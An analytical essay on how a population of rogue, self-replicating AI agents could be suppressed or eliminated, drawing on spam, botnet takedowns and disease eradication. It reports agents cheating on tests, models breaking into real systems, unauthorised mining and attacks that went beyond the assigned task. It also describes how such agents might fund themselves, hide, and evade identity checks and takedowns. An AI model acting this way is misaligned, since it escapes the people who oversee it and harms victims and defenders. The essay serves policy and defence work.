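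An agent could take extra computing power without wanting to escape, because it is useful for almost any hard task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train agents to pursue their tasks very aggressively, and that agents routinely cheated on METR's hardest tests.

METR's assessment was voluntary, and each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of any non-public information. METR also let the companies redact such information, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. The published account is therefore more likely to be too favorable to the companies than too harsh.

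By early December 2026, no one had confirmed a case of the full escape that Sourbut called hypothetical in October. In March, one commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* had given a 50% chance that the kind of agent it describes would appear by the end of the year.

### Filtering without an inbox

A mail provider can inspect every message because they all pass through its servers. A rogue AI could do harm with a stolen password, a false invoice or a flaw in a website, and no single company sees all three. The counterpart of a spam filter is therefore all the defences that possible victims already run, including mail filters, banks' fraud checks, login monitoring and software updates.

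These defences work without anyone having to establish whether the attacker is a person, an ordinary program or a rogue AI. They can also be shared, since a software update fixes the same flaw on every machine that installs it.

These controls work badly where misuse of a machine mostly harms people other than its owner. Somebody whose cheap television box runs part of a rogue AI may notice only that it has become slow. Internet providers could block port 25 on infected home computers, but a hijacked television box might not send traffic that is so easy to recognize. The variety of devices wouldn't necessarily protect them either. A small model in Zhou and Freeman's tests got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, whereas the author of conventional malware normally has to prepare it for each type.

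Mail filters also improve because somebody sees the spam they miss. Break-ins by AI systems have been harder to notice. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic announced them in July, after OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents and Anthropic had reviewed the records of more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic then contacted the organisations.

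Anthropic could do this because it had the records. An AI company would have similar records of a rogue agent that used its model, but it would need to know which customer to look at. If the agent instead ran its own model on hijacked machines, investigators would have only the traces it left on its victims' systems.

### Can identity checks do the work of sender reputation?

Email receivers judge a sender by its address, domain and history. The counterpart for rogue AI would be for hosting companies to check who rents a server, and for websites to check who is responsible for an agent that signs in.

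RepliBench offers some support for identity checks, which were among the things that stopped the 2025 models. Banks and payment companies require them too, so they can limit a rogue AI's access to money as well as servers. Models have improved so much since then that the checks are probably easier to get past, and not all hosting companies require them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but the rule would not have covered hosts in other countries.

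Identity checks also share a limitation with email authentication, because neither shows whether someone is honest. A hosting company may know who opened an account but not what now runs on the server. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that people may help these agents for money, because an agent persuaded them, or because they like the idea. It mentions one developer who wanted to create self-replicating agents and release them. Such a person's account would be genuine, and the agent on the server would become rogue only when the owner stopped supervising it.

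Checks on the agents themselves could help more. An agent might carry a signed credential that names the person or company responsible for it, much as a DKIM signature names a domain. Websites could then limit what unsigned agents can do, and complaints would count against the person or company named on the credential. According to the essay, it may become very hard to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones without something like this.

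Such a scheme would probably spread slowly unless somebody required it, as Gmail did with email authentication. Perhaps a few large cloud companies, or the companies that protect websites from automated traffic, could require it of agents. But agents are much more varied than mail servers, and a rogue AI that only needed somewhere to run could avoid the sites that checked.

### Closing servers when there is no controller

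A hosting company can shut down a rogue agent's server as easily as it can shut down a spammer's. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, this works well for an agent that is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary host. Noticing the agent is harder, because one that harms nobody looks like any other web application that uses a language model. The essay recommends that hosts plan now how they would find servers that frequently call language models and monitor those servers for signs of danger.

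Speed matters here for the same reason that it mattered with webmail accounts. Suppose that a copy makes $m$ attempts to start another copy before somebody shuts it down, and that each attempt succeeds with probability $q$. It then leaves $qm$ successors on average, and the population grows if

$$qm > 1$$

A copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself at the 6% success rate of Claude Opus 4 in Palisade's test, and between one and two at the 81% rate of Opus 4.6. But Palisade's target machines were vulnerable by design. If only one real machine in fifty were as easy to enter, even Opus 4.6 would need about 62 attempts, which would give defenders more time and probably more warning. The formula also leaves out cooperation between copies, which Crawley and Tanaka's model includes.

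Most botnet takedowns cut off the control servers without cleaning the infected computers, which is a more serious difference between spam and rogue AI. By Shadowserver's count, the number of infected addresses in the Grum botnet took about three months to halve after its takedown.

If each copy of a rogue AI can act without a controller, the only kind of takedown left is cleaning up the machines it runs on. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on household devices might double within days. If its population would otherwise double every three days, and owners and internet providers removed copies at the rate they removed Grum, it would double every 3.1 days instead. To hold the population steady, they would have to remove copies thirty times as fast as they removed Grum.

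The three-day figure is only an illustration, and no population could keep doubling for long, because it would run out of devices it could enter. Still, the comparison suggests the botnet takedowns are a poor precedent for a population without a controller. They are a better precedent for a rogue deployment that depends on one company's servers, which the company could disconnect all at once if it discovered the deployment.

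Defenders may have another way to reach many copies at once. Agents often run on the same publicly available software, and *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that a security flaw in it could let defenders shut down every agent that uses it. This resembles the police operation that removed Emotet from infected computers. However, developers are fixing flaws quickly, and their fixes protect rogue agents as well as legitimate ones.

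### Where would the money come from?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) estimated that rogue AI agents with 5% of the market for business email compromise would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FBI's figures for 2025 are roughly consistent with this. Victims reported losses of $3.05 billion, 5% of which is about $150 million, and many victims don't report their losses.

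A rogue AI wouldn't be able to keep all of that $150 million. The FBI's team for recovering stolen money got 58% of the money in its 2025 cases frozen. If banks froze the same share of everything a rogue AI stole, it would have about $64 million left. At the $30 a month that spammers paid for a web server, that would rent nearly 180,000 servers for a year, although a machine that can run a capable model costs far more.

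The banks that receive stolen money are one possible place to intervene, and they already have the staff and legal powers. But they are a weaker choke point than the banks that served spam-advertised shops, which had to take card payments from thousands of ordinary customers. A rogue AI would need only to receive a few large transfers and pay a few suppliers in any form they would accept.

The main weakness of cryptocurrency as a substitute was that the shops' customers had difficulty with Bitcoin, and a hosting company that accepts cryptocurrency doesn't have that difficulty. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers credit cards relatively easy to shut off, but says it is unclear how anyone would shut down a cryptocurrency token and that agents might move to new tokens faster than authorities could act.

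Some income wouldn't involve a victim. The essay lists paid online work, entertainment and donations as ways agents might support themselves, and notes that an agent can work for much less than a human. Payment controls on spam depended on complaints, and nobody would complain about a rogue AI that did cheap, competent translations. One commenter expects most self-replicating agents to live by honest trade and people to be glad to have them around. Payment companies would have little reason to look for such agents, even though they would still be rogue.

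Live Science also describes an agent, linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money without a customer, a payment from a victim or a bank.

The same commenter points out that present-day agents are bad at holding on to money because people can trick them out of it. An agent could guard against this by splitting its funds among a hundred copies, so that losing one wallet would leave ninety-nine. Freezing accounts one at a time would achieve little against such a population, though it would work better against a few agents that each held a large sum.

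The other half of this control is refusing to sell computing power, which METR also considered in 2024. It estimated that consumer graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, provided about a tenth of the computing power available for running AI models. After asking specialists whether the authorities could find a scattered network of computing clusters, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of it. It found no decisive barrier to a large rogue population.

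Yet METR gave the scenario a lower priority than other threats. One reason to do so, whatever weight METR gave it, is the size of the sums above. A few hundred million dollars a year is a lot of money for a criminal, but it buys only a small share of the computing power that a leading AI company uses. An AI that went rogue inside such a company could have access to much more from the start. METR assessed that danger in 2026.

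### The supplier that spammers never needed

Spammers could buy bulk-mail software once and keep it, but a rogue agent that relies on the best closed models has to go back to an AI company for every decision. Only a handful of companies offer models of that quality. For now, this gives defenders a choke point that has no equivalent in spam.

*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that AI companies work out how to recognise and block requests from rogue agents. The companies would have to act together, because an agent can switch from one to another. This control also weakens as open-weight models improve, because agents can run on those models without sending the companies any requests. When the essay appeared in March 2026, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent working over long periods. The essay gave this as a major reason for not expecting the first wave to do much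 harm, and put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%.

How long it lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for work that a model hasn't seen before.

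Suppose an agent needs a certain level of ability to survive on its own. AI companies control every model at that level from when the first closed model reaches it until an open-weight model does. On these estimates, that period lasts between three and ten months. The companies may have less time to act, since the first models at that level won't necessarily produce a rogue AI at once, and the companies may not recognise the danger until one does. Once an open-weight model catches up, a company can still stop its own model from joining a rogue population, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

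Hardware extends the period somewhat. The best open-weight models are large, and a rogue AI would normally need data-centre machines to run one at a useful speed. The owners of those machines could still shut it down, even though the model's developer could not. Zhou and Freeman's projection is worrying mainly because it would remove this second protection too. If small models continue to improve at their past rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance on the replication tests by the end of 2026. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion.)

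Running such a model on household devices is possible but extremely slow. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. The commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* who discussed wallets thought 5 million tokens would probably be enough for a new agent to start supporting itself. The 15 boxes would take nearly five months to produce that many.

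A smaller model would be faster but less reliable. Saxton ran a billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls some of the devices in his house, and gave it a list of three devices it could operate. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

These limits give AI companies and hosts a reason to act early, while a rogue population would still depend on them. Suppose half of a later population used closed models and the other half ran its own models. If all the AI companies cut off the half using closed models on the same day, the survivors would need only one doubling to make up the loss, which would take a few days at the rate Zhou and Freeman expect.

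## When is suppression a better choice than elimination for rogue AI?

A government facing a rogue AI population could keep cutting it back indefinitely or pay for one much larger effort to remove every rogue system. Economists have studied the same choice for infectious diseases, and their method shows which facts the decision depends on.

### Comparing a yearly bill with one large effort

Suppression costs money every year. Let $H$ be the harm that the remaining rogue systems do in a year, and $D$ the cost of defending against them. A cost that falls due later counts for less today, because money set aside now earns a return in the meantime. With a yearly discount rate $r$, the total cost of suppression is

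$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{H+D}{(1+r)^t}=\frac{H+D}{r}$$

At a rate of 3%, paying $1 a year for ever is equivalent to paying about $33 now.

Elimination costs a large sum $K$ at the start, followed by $W$ a year to watch for new rogue systems and remove them. It succeeds with probability $q$. If it fails, society has spent $K$ and still has to pay for suppression. The expected cost is therefore

$$K+\frac{qW+(1-q)(H+D)}{r}$$

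Suppose that harm and defence together cost $20 billion a year, which is Rao and Reiley's estimate for spam. The other figures have to be invented. Suppose also that an elimination effort costs $300 billion and has a 50% chance of success, and that monitoring after a success costs $10 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, suppression costs $667 billion in total, and elimination has an expected cost of $800 billion. Elimination would need a 90% chance of success to break even.

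Smallpox eradication was a far better bargain. Barrett (2004) calculates in *Eradication versus control* that about $100 million of international money saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, a return of 450 to 1 at a 3% discount rate. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, include the affected countries' own spending and still get 159 to 1.

Much of the saving from eradicating smallpox came from no longer having to protect against it. The United States had no smallpox when the worldwide campaign began, but it was spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other protection against imported cases. Barrett calls the saving from ending such work the "dividend" of eradication. *Optimal disease eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) derives a consequence of this dividend from a mathematical model. If eradication is feasible, the best policy is either eradication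 or a low level of vaccination, and never a permanently high level. A government that vaccinates almost enough people to end a disease pays nearly the full cost every year without getting the saving that eradication would bring.

If this result applied directly to rogue AI, intensive suppression would be the worst policy. But defenders could not stop watching for rogue AI, because anyone with a downloaded open-weight model could start a new rogue system. Efforts to eradicate yellow fever faced a similar problem. Miller and colleagues describe how transmission seemed to have ended in the Americas by 1928, until cases reappeared and investigators realised that the disease was also surviving outside humans. Model files on private hard drives would be the equivalent reservoir for rogue AI.

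Elimination might be possible, but eradication is not a realistic goal while capable models are public. Elimination would also save only part of what companies spend on defence, because they would still need software updates and fraud checks against human criminals. $D$ should therefore include only the extra spending that rogue AI causes.

Barrett's point about timing favours acting early. Eradicating a new disease takes fewer vaccinations than eradicating an established one, so it may be worth the cost only at first. A rogue population that began with ten systems and doubled every three days would pass 10,000 in a month. $K$ is probably lowest before such a population exists, when the work is to prevent the first escapes.

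### Why the last few cost the most

Vaccination teams reach people in towns first and people in remote places last, so each further percentage point of coverage costs more. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) reports that Guinea worm disease was down to 25 cases in 2016, when the cost per case was higher than ever before. An effort to eliminate rogue AI would similarly begin with careless systems at cooperative hosting companies. The last systems would be well hidden or on machines whose owners ignored every warning.

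Detection also has to improve as cases become rare. *Towards the endgame and beyond* warns that surveillance good enough for the earlier stages can miss infections at very low levels, leading governments to stop too early and the disease to return. In May 2004 Sudan found polio more than three years after its last reported case. Its surveillance had met the usual standards, but laboratory studies showed that one type of the virus had circulated unnoticed for more than three years and another for nearly five.

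More sensitive detection produces more false alarms, and the harm from shutting down legitimate AI systems by mistake or searching innocent people's computers belongs in $K$. Near the end of the smallpox campaign, laboratories tested thousands of skin samples from suspected cases. Smallpox was easier to detect than a competent rogue AI would be, because every infected person had a recognisable rash, while the AI would try to look like ordinary software.

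These difficulties have led some experts to prefer control even when a disease is nearly gone. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes critics who proposed in 2006 that the polio programme merge with ordinary vaccination work once cases fell to 500 a year. They doubted that eradication was feasible and thought it drew effort away from other health services. According to *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019*, modellers found that eradication was still the better economic choice, as long as it was feasible within a reasonable time. The dispute was therefore largely about $q$. A wrong guess can be expensive, as when the World Health Organization's earlier campaign against malaria used up more than $2 billion and failed.

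### How one country can defeat the effort

Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, explains the international problem with a simple condition. Let $R_0$ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The disease dies out in a country when the share of people with immunity, $p$, reaches $1-1/R_0$. For polio $R_0$ is about 6, so the share is 83%. Eradication requires every country to reach it:

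$$\min(p_1,p_2,\ldots,p_N)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{R_0}$$

Whether elimination succeeds depends on the country with the lowest immunity, however well the others do. If each rogue system would otherwise start five more, every country would have to prevent at least 80% of those starts.

In 2004 local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in polio vaccination because they believed the vaccine was contaminated. The worldwide campaign had already spent more than $3 billion over 16 years. Polio spread from Nigeria to at least nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run special vaccination programmes in areas with more than 300 million people.

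Kano's leaders acted on a false belief, but a well-informed government may also refuse to eliminate a disease. Suppose 100 countries would each gain $1 billion a year from ending a disease, and 99 of them have already eliminated it. Eliminating it in the last country would cost that country $50 billion. Its own gain is worth only about $33 billion at a 3% discount rate, so it has no financial reason to act, although the world would gain more than $3 trillion. The other countries' success also makes the last one less willing, because fewer infections now arrive from abroad.

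Other countries could pay a reluctant country to cooperate. Barrett calculates that the United States would have gained about 50 times its outlay if it had paid the entire international cost of smallpox eradication. It contributed more than any other country but far less than the whole amount, and the campaign was short of money throughout. Payment might not persuade a government that found rogue systems useful against its rivals.

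The most important practical advantage of suppression is that a country can do it without universal agreement, because its banks and companies benefit from their own defences whatever other countries do. Elimination within one country would also be worth less than it is for measles, since a rogue system could attack from a foreign server without crossing a border.

### The number that could decide the matter

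The comparison so far leaves out the possibility of a catastrophe. Let $n$ be the number of rogue systems, $h$ the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year, and $L$ the loss if that happens. When $nh$ is small, the expected loss each year is

$$n \times h \times L$$

In this example, there are 10,000 systems and the loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The other figures are the same as in the earlier example. The table adds the expected loss to the yearly cost of suppression.

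| Yearly chance per system ($h$) | Expected catastrophic loss per year | Total cost of suppression | Total cost of elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | $667 billion | $800 billion |
| One in a billion | $1 billion | $700 billion | $817 billion |
| One in 125 million | $8 billion | $933 billion | $933 billion |
| One in ten million | $100 billion | $4 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

If each rogue system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk barely affects the choice between suppression and elimination. At one in ten million, the expected loss from catastrophe is five times the total cost of spam, and elimination is clearly better even though it fails half the time. Across all 10,000 systems, that is a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, or about 5% over 50 years.

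Nobody has measured $h$, and observation could not determine it in time. If a large number of systems ran for a year without a catastrophe, observers could say with 95% confidence only that $h$ was below about three divided by the number of systems. Showing that $h$ was below one in ten million would take about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years with 10,000 systems.

The risk would also change as AI improved. UK AISI measures a model's cyber ability by how long the tasks it can reliably complete would take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. There is no reason to think that $h$ grows at the same rate, but if it did, it would rise from one in a billion to one in ten million in about two and a half years.

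The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to making policy with such numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar accidents, and card players can calculate odds from known rules, but the risk of AI catastrophe can't be estimated in either way. Experts' estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude.

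Nobody should present a value of $h$ as a finding, but the choice between suppression and elimination still depends on it. In this example, a government that chose suppression because it costs less would be acting as if $h$ were below one in 125 million, even if nobody had estimated it.

### If the systems act together

Spam losses are mostly small and independent of each other. One person's payment to a fake pharmacy doesn't make a stranger in another country more likely to pay, so a mail provider can predict the total and budget for it. But copies of one AI model have the same abilities and flaws, so they might all respond the same way to one event. They might also deliberately cooperate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio adds in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that copies on many computers could pool what each had learned.

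This affects how much suppression achieves, because suppression works mainly by reducing $n$. Each row of the next table starts from the assumption that 10,000 systems create a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and shows what happens if defenders remove nine-tenths of them.

| What could cause the catastrophe | Chance with 10,000 systems | Chance with 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Any one system acting alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
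| Any two systems that join forces | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A flaw that makes every copy turn harmful at once | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000, if 1,000 copies are enough |

Suppression works better against systems that need partners than the basic formula suggests. This fits Crawley and Tanaka's model, in which a cooperating population dies out if it is below its threshold. If the problem is a shared flaw, removing nine-tenths of the copies might achieve almost nothing, and the mix of models in the population could matter more than its size.

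### If losing money doesn't make an AI quit

A spammer stops when a campaign no longer pays, and may stop sooner if a better job comes along. A rogue AI trying to survive or finish some task could carry on at a loss until it ran out of money. To stop it, defenders would have to leave it unable to pay for computers, which is harder than making its business unprofitable.

Bengio thinks the most dangerous case is an AI whose main goal is to survive and reproduce. An AI without that goal could still seek power, because control over its surroundings would help it achieve almost any other goal.

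The available evidence concerns agents that exceed their instructions, not agents that try to keep themselves running. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of an OpenAI model. The model was asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, but it carried out unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Another AI system simulated the entire setting, and the filters that normally block such attacks were off. The result shows that a model can go beyond its task with no money at stake, but not that it would try to keep itself running after the task ended.

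### If a hidden system grows stronger by waiting

An unread spam message is no more dangerous after a year in the junk folder, but a hidden AI could spend that year collecting money, passwords and computing power.

Suppose that 1,000 new rogue systems appear each year, that defenders find half of the survivors every year, and that a system becomes twice as dangerous with each year it remains free. Last year's systems are half as numerous as the new ones but twice as dangerous, so they pose the same total risk, as does each older group. After ten years the population has levelled off at about 2,000, so suppression would seem to be working to anyone who only counted systems, but the total risk is ten times what it was in the first year.

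If defenders found three-quarters of the survivors each year instead, the total risk would level off at twice the first year's figure. The outcome depends on whether defenders remove systems faster than the survivors gain power.

A rogue AI that hides can still lose the computers it runs on. It has to keep paying for a rented server, and it may lose a hijacked machine to a software update or a new owner. Its model also becomes outdated as defenders get better ones. It could download a newer open-weight model, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to keep up. The systems most likely to survive for years would be those that hid well and managed their money carefully.

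### What one capable system can now do

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported the clearest evidence so far of what a single AI system can do to a protected network. Zero Energy is a simulated company with separate networks for its offices, management systems and research. UK AISI had not planted a way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to obtain the credentials of the research network's main administrator.

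GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

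Several of the test conditions helped the models:

- UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.
- Automatic security software was running on the machines, but no person or AI responded to signs of an attack.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's settings let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

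The network was also small and had no real users, old equipment or cloud services. Real company networks have more weaknesses in some respects, but the better-defended ones also have staff who watch for intruders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. The five hours in that headline can't be typical, since the median time was three times as long.

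The result weakens one reason for thinking that $h$ must be tiny, which is that a lone system would need human experts to get into a protected network. The cost is also low enough to allow many failures, since $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts at $168 each. The result doesn't measure $h$ itself, because stealing one administrator's credentials is not a catastrophe.

Both models are closed, so OpenAI can refuse to serve a rogue agent that depends on them. UK AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks in 2025, and later found a narrower gap. It warned that these findings don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. If they do, and the gap is no wider than in 2025, anyone could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by about autumn 2027.

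### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-developed argument for relying on defence, using email as an example. A model asked to write a persuasive message can't distinguish marketing from phishing, so restricting the model either blocks honest users or fails to stop criminals. Mail filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kind of defence to protect against an AI that acts against its makers' wishes.

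Suppression measures are useful even if rogue AI never becomes a serious problem, whereas an elimination effort would be largely wasted. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and they know those systems better. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining powerful models to a few companies would give up some of this advantage. It would also leave many services dependent on the same models, so that one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

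*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that restrictions on the best models would delay access by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control open-weight models and perhaps research. The paper concedes that a short delay can help defenders prepare, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

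None of this is an argument for tolerating a rogue population. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. One of their reasons is that an AI that misunderstood its instructions would fail at minor tasks, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. But a rogue AI has no owner who can do that. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect few rogue systems than to expect those few to be harmless.

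Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more necessary.

### The case for prevention

If one capable enough rogue AI could cause a catastrophe alone, reducing the population from 10,000 to ten would not make the world safe. Bengio argues that such a system is possible in principle. The human brain shows that a physical machine can reach human-level intelligence, and computers can copy themselves and share information much faster than people can. Once the method is public and cheap enough, a single person who wants mass destruction could build such a system. Others might build one by accident while competing for profit or military advantage.

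Bengio doesn't claim to know how likely this is, and says that AI systems this dangerous did not exist when he was writing. His argument is based on the size of the possible loss and the lack of any proven way to make such a system safe. It is a stronger argument for preventing escapes and dangerous designs than for hunting down rogue systems afterwards, because anyone who could build one could also build a replacement.

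Governments that wait for a clear warning could act too late. Suppose a capable AI escaped and governments agreed within weeks to shut down every large data centre. A copy might already be running on a few ordinary computers, and the shutdown would have disabled the AI systems best able to search for it. Governments could instead keep those systems running and let them fight the rogue AI at a speed people couldn't follow, but governments would then have to trust AIs they might not be able to control either.

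A low failure rate can also produce a large rogue population. If 1% of a million agents escaped their owners' control, there would be 10,000 rogue systems, as in the example.

Both positions call for many of the same first steps, since better security makes both escape and later attacks harder. They differ on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, partly so that defenders can use it, and they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For somebody who wants to prevent rogue AI, the problem is that nobody can recall downloaded copies. The choice depends on whether open-weight models help defenders more than they help rogue systems, which can't be determined from the December tests because nobody was defending the network.

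### When would tolerance be defensible?

Rearranging the two cost formulas gives the first condition. Suppression is cheaper than elimination when

$$nhL \;<\; W+\frac{rK}{q}-(H+D)$$

In the running example, the right-hand side is $8 billion a year. If elimination had only a one-in-ten chance of success, that figure would rise to $80 billion, and suppression would be the cheaper choice up to a risk of about one in 12.5 million per system. Society would then accept more danger from rogue AI only because it had no good alternative, which is a reason to develop better removal methods before they are needed.

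Some rogue systems would be much more dangerous than others. Suppose that 9,990 of them were simple agents, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and ten were highly capable, each with a chance of one in 100,000. The simple agents would add about $1 million a year to the expected loss, and the capable ones $10 billion. A government could reasonably tolerate the first group while doing everything possible to eliminate the second, but only if it could tell them apart, and a capable system would have good reason to pretend to be a simple one.

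The table sets out the conditions that follow from these arguments, with signs that each had failed.

| Condition for tolerance | Sign that it had failed |
|---|---|
| No single system is likely to cause a catastrophe | Investigators find a rogue system that can break into well-defended networks without help |
| Defenders remove systems faster than survivors gain power | The systems they find are older, or hold more money and computing power, than those they found a year earlier |
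| Systems neither cooperate nor share a dangerous flaw | Systems with different origins share money or stolen passwords, or many copies change their behaviour on the same day |
| Defenders know roughly how many systems exist | Most discoveries come from victims or by accident |
| Elimination remains possible if tolerance fails | More of the systems run their own models, or operate from countries that refuse to help |

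Ecologists have a method that could help with the fourth condition. Suppose that one team finds 400 rogue systems and another, working separately, finds 300, and that 60 systems are on both lists. The first team found 20% of the second team's systems, so it has probably found about 20% of the whole population, which would then number about 2,000. If the overlap shrinks while both teams search as hard as before, more systems are escaping notice. But systems that neither team can detect would not affect the overlap, so the true number could be much higher.

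Current reporting falls well short of this. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that serious incidents may go unreported, and cites two involving AI agents, from May and June 2026, that became known only later.

Governments would also need to decide in advance which signs would make them stop tolerating the rogue population. If the population doubled every three days, a month spent arguing about whether it was growing would leave them with about a thousand times as many systems to remove.
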